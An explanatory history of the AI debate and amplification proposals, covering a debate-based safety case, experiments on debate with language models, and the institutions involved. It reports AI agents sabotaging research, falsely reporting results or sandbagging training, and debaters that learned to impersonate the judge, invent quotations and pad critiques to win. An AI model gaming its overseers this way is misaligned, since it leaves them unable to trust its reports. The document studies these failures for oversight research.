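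Bob can go along because the usual objective is to minimise his losses in the worst case. In that case he loses every round whatever he does, so any strategy counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the rounds he could have won. Ordinary training would probably avoid this particular problem too, since it rewards actual wins and Bob could win every round by disagreeing.

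Lechner and colleagues also give an example that is harder to dismiss, in which opposed debaters can end up wrong on half of the questions even with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of answering correctly, and developers can't reward that directly when nobody knows the correct answers. Irving and colleagues rejected a cooperative reward for the same reason in 2018.

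Wrong verdicts do more damage in this model than wrong labels do in ordinary learning, where a good learner's error rate eventually falls to roughly the share of wrong labels. In debate, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d now measures how hard the judge is to learn, so even a few could cause many mistakes if the judge is hard to learn.

In partial reply, the 2023 paper assumes that the debaters already know a lot about human judgment from their earlier training, so they wouldn't have to learn it from verdicts alone. It concedes that this might attribute too much to current models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, in prover-estimator debate, developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if it hasn't. This would be a useful warning, provided developers can measure such small differences.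 Neither reply includes a training method that anyone has proved will work.

### A safety case based on debate

In 2025, a team at the UK AI Security Institute that included Irving sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch sets out what developers would have to establish before relying on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training after deployment.

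The argument consists of four claims, each of which depends on something that nobody has proved.

| Claim | What remains unproved |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate. | Training finds the best strategies, and the agent doesn't deliberately hold back. |
| Being good at debate makes it mostly honest. | The questions have stable arguments, and the judges make no serious systematic mistakes. |
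| It doesn't become much less honest in deployment. | Continued training keeps up as the agent's work changes. |
| The company can tolerate some errors. | A few false answers can't add up to a disaster. |

Theorems about debate are relevant mainly to the second claim. Under the conditions of the prover-estimator theorem, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, but only on average over questions like those in training. An agent could be honest about almost everything and still lie about the few results that matter most. The argument therefore needs the fourth claim, which restricts it to work in which no small set of answers is critical.

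Lechner and colleagues' objection applies to the first claim. An agent that wants to keep a bad habit might also avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward, and a proof about the best strategy doesn't help if the agent never tries that strategy. The institute's team presented these gaps as research problems to solve before anyone could use the argument for a real system.

Irving brought debate from OpenAI to the institute, but the 2018 paper did not address what else would have to be true for a company to safely deploy a system trained with it.

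## Debate experiments with language models

In his March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving described a first step towards debates between language models. One model answers a question and another makes a single counterargument, perhaps only by pointing to the word or phrase that deserves a closer look. He expected these "shallow" debates to work better than answers alone on at least some tasks. A model that had learned to criticise its own answers could also use the criticism to improve them, and debates could get longer as models improved.

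### Critics at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers built the critic after Irving left. William Saunders, who had made the web interface for the 2019 debates, published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* in 2022 with Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Jan Leike and others. Their models wrote critiques of summaries to help human evaluators. Nat McAleese, Leike and colleagues did the same for model-written programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critiques in both projects helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that criticism keeps pace as models grow.

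This was the first half of Irving's plan, in which a weaker evaluator gets one specific objection to an answer. It left out the contest that Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018, because OpenAI's critics were meant to help the evaluator rather than beat the answerer. In a third OpenAI project, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues in 2024 trained models to write solutions that a small verifier model could check. This made the reasoning easier to follow, but no second model presented objections to the verifier.

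### A story the judge can't read

Most researchers outside OpenAI began with the contest instead. To test it, they needed questions that the judge couldn't answer alone but whose answers were known. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions that Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) had written about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters read the story and argue for two different answers, one of which is right. The judge sees only the passages of the story that the debaters quote.

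Researchers usually compare debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answers unaided. In the other, called consultancy, a single speaker argues for an answer the researchers assigned, often the wrong one, and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a person evaluates a model that has learned to win their approval. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opposing debater must be contributing something.

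The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish, Bowman and colleagues had people argue about QuALITY questions in one-turn and then two-turn debates. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

Julian Michael and others at NYU got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and more practice. They hired members of the university's debating team, who worked several hours a week for several months and took every role. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) reports that by the later stages, judges were right about 84% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than with consultancy. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies, because a judge with a single adviser has to do more of the questioning. But judges still confidently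 chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and debate didn't help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

### Anthropic's fork of the proposal

Bowman was then working with people at NYU and Anthropic on a research agenda he called "a fork of a longer-standing series of ideas". He pointed in particular to the 2018 debate paper and related work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and Evan Hubinger, and acknowledged "a big debt" to earlier versions of debate.

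The agenda kept the core of the 2018 game, with two models that learn to win before a weaker human judge. Several of the rules changed:

- Researchers assign the answers. In 2018, debaters chose their own and could agree.
- The judge takes part in the conversation, as Irving himself later thought she should.
- She evaluates the entire transcript. Anthropic (2023) dropped the tree structure of some earlier versions and didn't ask her to focus on a single disputed point.
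- She trains extensively on questions with known answers.
- She can decline to decide. If one side argued better but didn't prove its case, she should say 50–50.

Anthropic expected the single transcript to make debates less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely expensive to settle and perhaps others impossible. Bowman accepted that his version fails when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, whereas the 2018 paper was aimed at such questions.

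An audience member at Bowman's talk asked why anyone should have to argue for a position they don't believe. In peer review, the author defends a claim sincerely and the reviewer looks for faults. Bowman replied that peer review works because we trust people to mean what they say, and we can't assume that a model does. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, though he expected debaters to get more freedom once the questions became open-ended.

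Ansh Radhakrishnan led Anthropic's first experiments with models, which used Claude 2. Each debater wrote one long argument, and the judge was another copy of Claude 2 trained on correct verdicts. The team improved the debaters with reinforcement learning, and also by generating several arguments and keeping the one that most swayed the judge. The debaters gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means they would beat their former selves about 64% of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, even though the debater assigned the wrong answer also became more persuasive. Bowman still described the absolute scores as "not great".

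### Stronger debaters, weaker judges

In February 2024, Akbir Khan and nine co-authors, including Bowman and Radhakrishnan, published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the hidden story and the assigned answers but replaced the human debaters with models of varying persuasiveness. Debate helped both humans and weaker models judge the answers. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but under consultancy more persuasion made the verdicts worse.

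That contrast was partly due to a flaw in the model judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the judge had sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the claims are false, a judge that accepts 90% of claims whether or not they are true is right only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is an easy baseline to beat.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. They also revived an idea from 2018 by training their debaters against copies of themselves instead of only selecting persuasive arguments. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but there was no such gain under consultancy. However, the story was still hidden from the judges.

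DeepMind removed that advantage in the same year. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. Debate still did better than consultancy, but by less, and it didn't reliably beat a judge who answered alone. The team also tried "open" debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it, a partial return to the 2018 rules.

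A judge who can't see the story can do well just because the debaters quote the right passage, even if she is poor at weighing arguments. Bowman had noticed the related problem that a long enough debate about a story ends up quoting all of it.

### One critique of a visible answer

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tested debate on visible problems again, using newer language models than those studies had. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct.

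Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything scores 74% and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1 instead. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict and was right, FP the times it gave that verdict and was wrong, and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which averages to 0.43.

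| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks the work itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

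The last column covers only correct verdicts. The first three gains are statistically significant, although the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the critic's advantage and the judge's testing from each other or from general ability.

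Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In training, that is the more useful improvement, because a model rewarded for a bad answer learns to repeat it. Verdicts with and without extra rounds of argument agreed 94% to 99% of the time. So the useful procedure that needed the least compute was one answer, one critique and one verdict, essentially the shallow debate that Irving had described seven years earlier.

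These critics weren't trained to win, though, and could agree with the proposer, so they had no incentive to mislead anyone. When debate worked, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's view. This is good when the critic is honest, but the experiment didn't test whether competition keeps the critic honest, which the 2018 proposal relies on.

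### Selecting and training for victory

Arcadia Alignment, a research group whose debate work involves Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the UK institute's safety case, has tried a cheaper substitute for training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then worked out what would happen if each side kept only its most successful efforts. If someone draws n solutions at random from a pool of N and keeps the one the judge likes best, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r-th from the bottom is

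$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

If a model is equally likely to produce any of 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw and an 18% chance of appearing in ten. Raising n, the number of draws, therefore imitates stronger training without changing the model.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy while raising the approval rate. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal round helped further on programs and ARC puzzles but hurt results on formal mathematical proofs. Making the critic more persuasive brought no measurable gain in any of the three domains. If that held generally, an ordinary model told to criticise would be enough, and there would be little need for the competitive training central to debate. Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim that it holds generally.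 The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selecting among existing solutions can't produce a trick that the model would never have tried.

Actual training at DeepMind, reported in August 2026, produced a different result. Kenton and colleagues had one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play both Alice, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who attacks her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If, for example, six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The team knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

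Harri Edwards, who had commented on the 2018 paper while at OpenAI, and Brown-Cohen are among the authors. This design is closer to the 2018 game than most earlier ones, because Alice chooses her own answer and a single model learns by playing against itself. But Bob never proposes an answer, and he earns more by attacking even when Alice is right. In the 2018 game, he could have given the same answer as Alice.

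When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or Bob. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two (2.1 points of 4.7). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain. On a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that peaks early and then declines isn't much use.

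They had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get this result. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because their length impressed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. A concurrent project they discuss, which used smaller models and easier mathematics, produced more accurate answers but also a critic that had learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

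Instructions to be honest didn't restrain Bob either. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to nitpick anyway because he got no reward for confirming them. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to solve the problems anyway, although a model that follows a bad prompt is much easier to correct than one with a bad aim of its own.

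Two other experiments tested the relationship between Bob and the judge. In one, the team weakened the judge by allowing it no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words. Bob then began inventing quotations, and letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the other, the team used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, but he improved only slowly. He did well when rewarded only for labelling solutions correctly, so he could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble convincing the judge.

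Kenton and colleagues also found that critics that weren't trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that unoptimised critics were enough. One possible explanation is that a model in training can learn habits that work on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to counter them. Selecting the best of ten solutions to one question doesn't create such habits. Neither team has tested this explanation, and DeepMind's experiments with fixed critics were preliminary.

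### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge may be right after a debate because she already knew the answer. If 85% of judges are right before the debate and 85% are right after it, their final accuracy is high, but the debate did not improve it. Comparing the judges with a separate group that answers unaided can show the debate's average effect. Asking the same judges before and after also shows who changed their minds, and in which direction.

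Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made that comparison the focus of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The team, mainly at universities in Argentina, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair is about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second statement, which is false. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, so that debate had about as much chance to mislead people as to correct them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

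Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and finished only about 9 points ahead. Its final score is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In another version, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance, but Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that corrections carry over to related beliefs.

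Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having the judges discuss the debate. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not raise accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved. Confident judges were also right more often: across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of individual verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those from people who were at least 85% confident. Counting only those confident verdicts, as Bowman's plan to let judges abstain would suggest, means discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts.

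The model judges gave no such consistent result. Some answered from prior knowledge. Others were instructed to hold a general belief, which was right for half of them and wrong for the other half.

| Judge | Correct with its own knowledge, before → after debate | Correct with an assigned belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
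| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain with its own knowledge, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. Three much smaller models all became less accurate with debate when they used their own knowledge, and the accuracy of one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

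An average effect near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Without a split by prior belief, debate and consultancy would both have seemed to have almost no effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges. Debate strengthened the judges' prior beliefs, raising accuracy from 91% to 93% among those who started out right and lowering it from 13% to 8% among those who started out wrong. Consultancy weakened prior beliefs, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second.

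It isn't clear how much this tells us about belief. Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false claim may only be following the first instruction. They acknowledge this, and it makes their comparison between people and models less direct than the title suggests.

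### Why the studies disagree

Few of these experiments tested the 2018 proposal as written, and they departed from it in different places.

| Study | Who chose the answers | What the judge lacked | How debaters learned to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | the debaters | the ability to judge the answer alone | training against themselves |
| Michael and others, NYU, 2023 | the researchers | the story | practice, as human debaters |
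| Anthropic, 2023 | the researchers | the story | training and selection of arguments |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | the researchers | the story | selection of arguments |
| DeepMind, 2024 | the researchers, or one debater | skill | no training |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | the proposer | skill | no training |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Alice | skill | training against themselves |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | the researchers | familiarity with the topic | no training |

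Hidden information explains much of the early disagreement. A judge who hasn't read the story starts near 50% on a two-choice question and can learn a lot from a quotation. Most of Carro and colleagues' larger model judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training and started above 84%, so a debate could add little.

The comparison also depends on how the consultancy baseline is set up. Consultancy looks worse if researchers make the consultant defend a claim it wouldn't have chosen, as most early studies did. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own solution, which is a fairer test of what a critic adds. On the programming tasks, they also tested whether a second consultant would do as well as a critic, and with their stronger Qwen pairing it didn't.

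The studies also measure success differently. Michael, Khan and Carro checked whether the judge reached the right verdict, while Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study measured whether training made the answers better. One can improve while the other gets worse. In one of the 2026 study's experiments with a weakened judge, Bob had instructions to mislead and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as usual.

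It is less clear how large the gap in ability between debater and judge should be. DeepMind's 2024 study found that debate could hurt when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, and Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their model judges. This suggests that debate works best when the gap is moderate. But their human judges benefited most consistently, even though they were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability on these topics. Elasky and colleagues' rule, that the critic must be better than the judge and the judge must check the critic's claims, might explain this if people check more carefully than small models do. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap deliberately, and their human judges read arguments from models not trained to win debates.

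## What OpenAI and the later hosts contributed

OpenAI published the first experiments on both proposals, but most later tests of debate took place elsewhere. There are at least three ways to interpret the evidence about OpenAI's role, though the people involved have not argued for any of them.

On the least flattering reading, OpenAI only employed the authors. Christiano had the amplification loop before he was an intern, Irving reached debate through amplification and DeepMind's AlphaGo, and a university could have run most of the early experiments. If this is right, the proposals should change little with each move, and work on them should end at a host when their authors leave.

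Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed the proposals themselves. Amplification gained a network that imitates the person. Debate gained cross-examination and payments for choosing the next point, and researchers found a way it can fail. If OpenAI was responsible, these changes should have depended on something only OpenAI had, and groups elsewhere shouldn't have made them in the same years.

Another possibility is that OpenAI mattered mainly because it brought Christiano, Irving, Amodei and later Barnes together. If so, new ideas should appear soon after people start working together and should combine what each of them brought. It also shouldn't matter much which organisation was paying them. The right explanation may be different for debate and amplification.

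### Why they joined and why they left

Christiano's doctorate was in learning theory, and he told TIME magazine that theoretical research was his natural strength. He spent four years on experiments largely because experimental work on alignment was so undeveloped, and at OpenAI he could help it get started. He gave another reason, which had little to do with his own proposals, in his 2021 question-and-answer session. He thought people might fail to align powerful systems by doing a poor job at a critical time, even if the problem isn't especially hard, and that the best protection would be teams with practice at aligning the most advanced models. He thought such teams would also be important if the problem does need big new ideas, because someone will still have to test and adopt them.

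Amplification came later in his plan. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if it worked. Amplification needs expensive judgments too. He therefore started with RLHF, partly to give people a reason to work on its flaws. He planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. Counting from mid-2017, that puts the prototype in early 2021, some months before OpenAI published the book project.

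Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. At Google Brain he had co-led a project on neural networks that prove theorems, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. His most recent moves had little to do with debate. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined the UK institute mainly because of its role in policy, and that he left in 2026 for family reasons.

Christiano had always expected to go back to theory, and he didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if he hadn't ended up managing the alignment team when Irving moved to DeepMind. Then Amodei and other colleagues left to found Anthropic, so he had fewer people to talk to inside OpenAI and more outside it. He also thought the upheaval was a good time to change his team's management, though he said this might have been a rationalisation. He told TIME he had also thought a little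 about policy, where he saw value in experts who don't look like partisans of an AI company.

Irving now thinks many safety researchers should leave AI companies for governments and nonprofits, partly because the companies will take over some of the work they leave behind. OpenAI did this when he left, but it used Christiano's time to do so. The company therefore affected Christiano's research, in this case mostly by delaying theoretical work he wanted to do.

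### What the recollections can settle

In the same question-and-answer session, Christiano named two candidates for the work he was proudest of. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was the line of theory that led from approval-directed agents and informed oversight to amplification, and then to a clear picture of amplification's limits and his research at ARC.

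His answer suggests that he saw amplification as part of one line of thought that started before OpenAI and continued after it. It is weaker evidence that he credits OpenAI with RLHF and only himself with amplification, because the question was about what he was proud of, not where the ideas came from, and he said the answer depended on how one divides up his work. Work on the theory also continued during his years at OpenAI, where the physics debates exposed some of the limits he had in mind.

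The 2023 essay needs more caution, because Christiano wrote it to defend his work on RLHF against people who thought it had done more harm than good. Presenting RLHF as groundwork for something safer helps his defence. But he didn't invent this motive afterwards, since he was already prioritising a working implementation in March 2017. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, he described his job as writing code, running experiments and working out what capabilities aligned AI would need in five, ten or twenty years.

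Irving's own accounts suggest that debate grew out of his conversations with Christiano, rather than being an idea he brought to OpenAI. In 2019 he traced it to long discussions with Christiano about amplification. In a later forum comment, he wrote that he began thinking about AI safety in detail at the same time as he began working with others on it, so there was no long period when he had developed views but hadn't "spent months talking to Paul". Christiano's sentence in the essay, that Irving was excited on joining OpenAI about starting with RLHF and then going beyond it using debate, could be read to mean that Irving already had the idea. But Christiano was summarizing several years in a few paragraphs, and Irving is the better source on where his own idea came from.

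Irving also wrote that he brought different tools to those conversations, especially a better sense of numerical algorithms and of how a method behaves when its steps contain small errors. This supports the view that OpenAI mattered as a meeting place, since debate combined his interests with a scheme Christiano already had.

Amodei's influence is clearest in RLHF. Christiano had considered using an algorithm to supply the feedback in the first version, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that results with real people would be more compelling. The first amplification experiment, in a 2018 paper Amodei co-wrote, still used a program in place of the human expert.

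### The safety teams at OpenAI

In April 2019, OpenAI had a safety group with four teams, alongside its capability and policy groups, according to the slides *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). Irving led Reflection, which worked on learning what people want by asking them questions. Clarity interpreted the inner workings of neural networks, Robustness studied what can go wrong even when the training objective is right, and Foresight studied how networks improve as they get larger.

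Irving wanted to combine debate with interpretability work like Clarity's. Suppose one model plays both debaters, Alice and Bob. If Alice gives an answer because it serves a hidden aim, Bob can see this but the judge can't, so Bob's accusation sounds baseless. If interpretability tools could display the relevant part of Alice's network, Bob could point to it. Irving said the details were unclear. OpenAI's debate experiments later that year used human debaters, so they couldn't test the idea.

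The slides also contain early versions of two problems that have since taken up much of the research. One is how to treat a missing counterargument, as when Bob fails to find the black swan. Irving listed several ways to train models to allow for the limits of Bob's search, ending with "Something else?" For example, developers could have Bob search for n steps and then for 2n, and use the longer search to teach a model what to conclude when the shorter one finds nothing. This works only for searches slightly longer than the shorter one. Barnes later ran into a more damaging form of the same problem, the obfuscated argument.

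The other problem is how a debater can defend an intuition, such as the forecast of rain. Irving suggested that Alice could claim that a network trained on a particular set of past examples would make the same prediction, and Bob could then dispute any of the examples. As stated, this would take an impractical amount of computation and require people to trust ordinary supervised learning. ARC's later work on unreported knowledge addresses a closely related problem.

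The OpenAI group therefore shared several research problems before it broke up, and its members kept working on them elsewhere. OpenAI was probably more than an employer to them, though this doesn't show that its computers or money contributed to the work.

### Departures, Superalignment and the present

In 2018 Irving started a larger team to train language models with human feedback. The team finished its first project in 2019 and had to build much of its own infrastructure, because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. Amodei has since said that one reason for scaling up language models was that existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. If so, OpenAI's safety researchers helped create the large models that tests of debate and amplification would later need.

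After Irving left, Christiano took over the team, which produced the follow-up work on summaries and began the book project. Some members started applying the results to products, and that work moved to a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Jan Leike succeeded Christiano, who left at the start of 2021, and OpenAI later built its critique-writing models.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. Leike expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight, along with interpretability and adversarial testing, to align models roughly as capable as human researchers. He and Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

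OpenAI's current use of either proposal is harder to establish. In August 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all rely on character training, a lot of monitoring and some version of scalable oversight, by which he meant training in which models help to supervise themselves as they get stronger. He also believes that AI companies have trained reasoning models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, though he said he didn't know this for certain because he hadn't worked at an AI company in that period. If he is right, OpenAI uses something like the critique from a one-step debate. It is unclear from his description whether a critic is ever rewarded for beating the model it criticises, which would make the process a debate in the 2018 sense.

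### What the later hosts say they are working towards

DeepMind has the most continuous record on debate. In 2022, Irving's team there wrote in the recruitment notice *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* that it would "continue to build out towards debate". That year, AXRP covered three of his DeepMind projects that were meant as steps towards debate. One used language models to find flaws in language models, another trained a model called GopherCite to support its claims with citations, and the third estimated how uncertain a model should be about the quality of an answer. Debaters need these abilities to attack arguments, quote evidence and admit doubt.

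The recruitment notice also mentions cross-examination, so Irving had adopted the game as Barnes's group revised it, not only the 2018 version. DeepMind continued to work on debate after he left for government, with Kenton and colleagues' training experiments and Brown-Cohen's latest proofs, so it had done more than give Irving a place to work.

We can't tell from this how much DeepMind relies on debate. Rohin Shah, its head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence, spoke in more general terms when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He treats the oversight of superhuman systems as something researchers can already work on by trial and error. Irving is less hopeful, for the same reason he disagreed with Amodei at OpenAI.

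Anthropic's clearest statement about debate is its 2023 agenda, which is old enough to be weak evidence of its current priorities. Irving describes Anthropic's current approach to character training as teaching a model good values and explaining them, with a few hard rules. He says OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. A company could use debate with either approach, but neither requires it.

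The UK AI Security Institute is committed to the alignment problem more than to any one solution. It funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, for which Irving announced more than £15 million from the institute and its partners in other governments, industry and philanthropy. The project received over 800 applications from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, but the project was £13–17 million short of what it needed to fund them. The institute's own researchers have sketched a safety case based on debate, but they have also doubted that existing debate protocols are good enough.

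Irving said that the institute gave him a closeness to national security work, policy and other governments that he hadn't had at OpenAI or DeepMind, and that other governments sometimes listen only to governments. This may help explain the safety case, since governments that worry about powerful AI need some way to assess a company's claim that its system is safe, but it doesn't help a judge detect lies in a debate.

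The portfolio of Irving's new organisation, Resolution, covers scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory, the study of model personalities, agent foundations and philosophy. He has announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. He argues that Resolution will stand out because AI companies do hardly any theory. Debate is at least a partial exception, since Brown-Cohen published new theorems about it from DeepMind two months after the interview.

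### Four contributions, host by host

| Host | Idea | Form | Means | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, before OpenAI | amplification | the training loop and the argument for its safety | small grants | critics at MIRI and elsewhere |
| OpenAI | debate; the obfuscated-arguments problem | a network that imitates the person; cross-examination | GPT-3, labellers, paid judges | Christiano, Irving, Amodei, Barnes, Voss |
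| Ought | none of its own | judging an argument in pieces | participants and software | a small staff, with help from OpenAI |
| DeepMind | recursive reward modelling | debate between players with limited computing power | Gemini models, trained as debaters | Leike, then Brown-Cohen, Piliouras and Kenton |
| ARC | unreported knowledge as a problem in its own right | a search for methods that work in the worst case | staff time | Christiano and other theorists |
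| Anthropic, with NYU | none of its own | a single transcript and a trained judge | Claude models, student debaters | Bowman, Radhakrishnan and others |
| UK AI Security Institute | none of its own | prover-estimator debate, with DeepMind; the safety case | grants to outside researchers | researchers and policymakers |

Some of these entries are stronger evidence of a host's contribution than others. Debate is listed under OpenAI because Irving developed it there, but that doesn't mean OpenAI caused it. Christiano's advice also contributed to DeepMind's recursive reward modelling.

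The institutions' clearest contribution was the means to run experiments. OpenAI's book project and DeepMind's attempt to train both debaters each required access to a language model that was very large for its time. Changes to the form of the methods depended less on equipment. Cross-examination came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, and the protocols for limited debaters came from collaboration with theorists. Such people could have worked at several of these hosts, although a host still had to hire them. Irving says he brought Barnes into OpenAI himself, so even in hiring it's hard to separate the host's contribution from the researcher's.

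### Without OpenAI

Both proposals need a way to train models on expensive judgments, and RLHF provides one. In the Dwarkesh Patel interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said he had pretty much expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed, arguing that if RLHF had been inevitable, other companies focused on AI capabilities would have built their own version before ChatGPT came out. The commenter said that only Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees, had done so.

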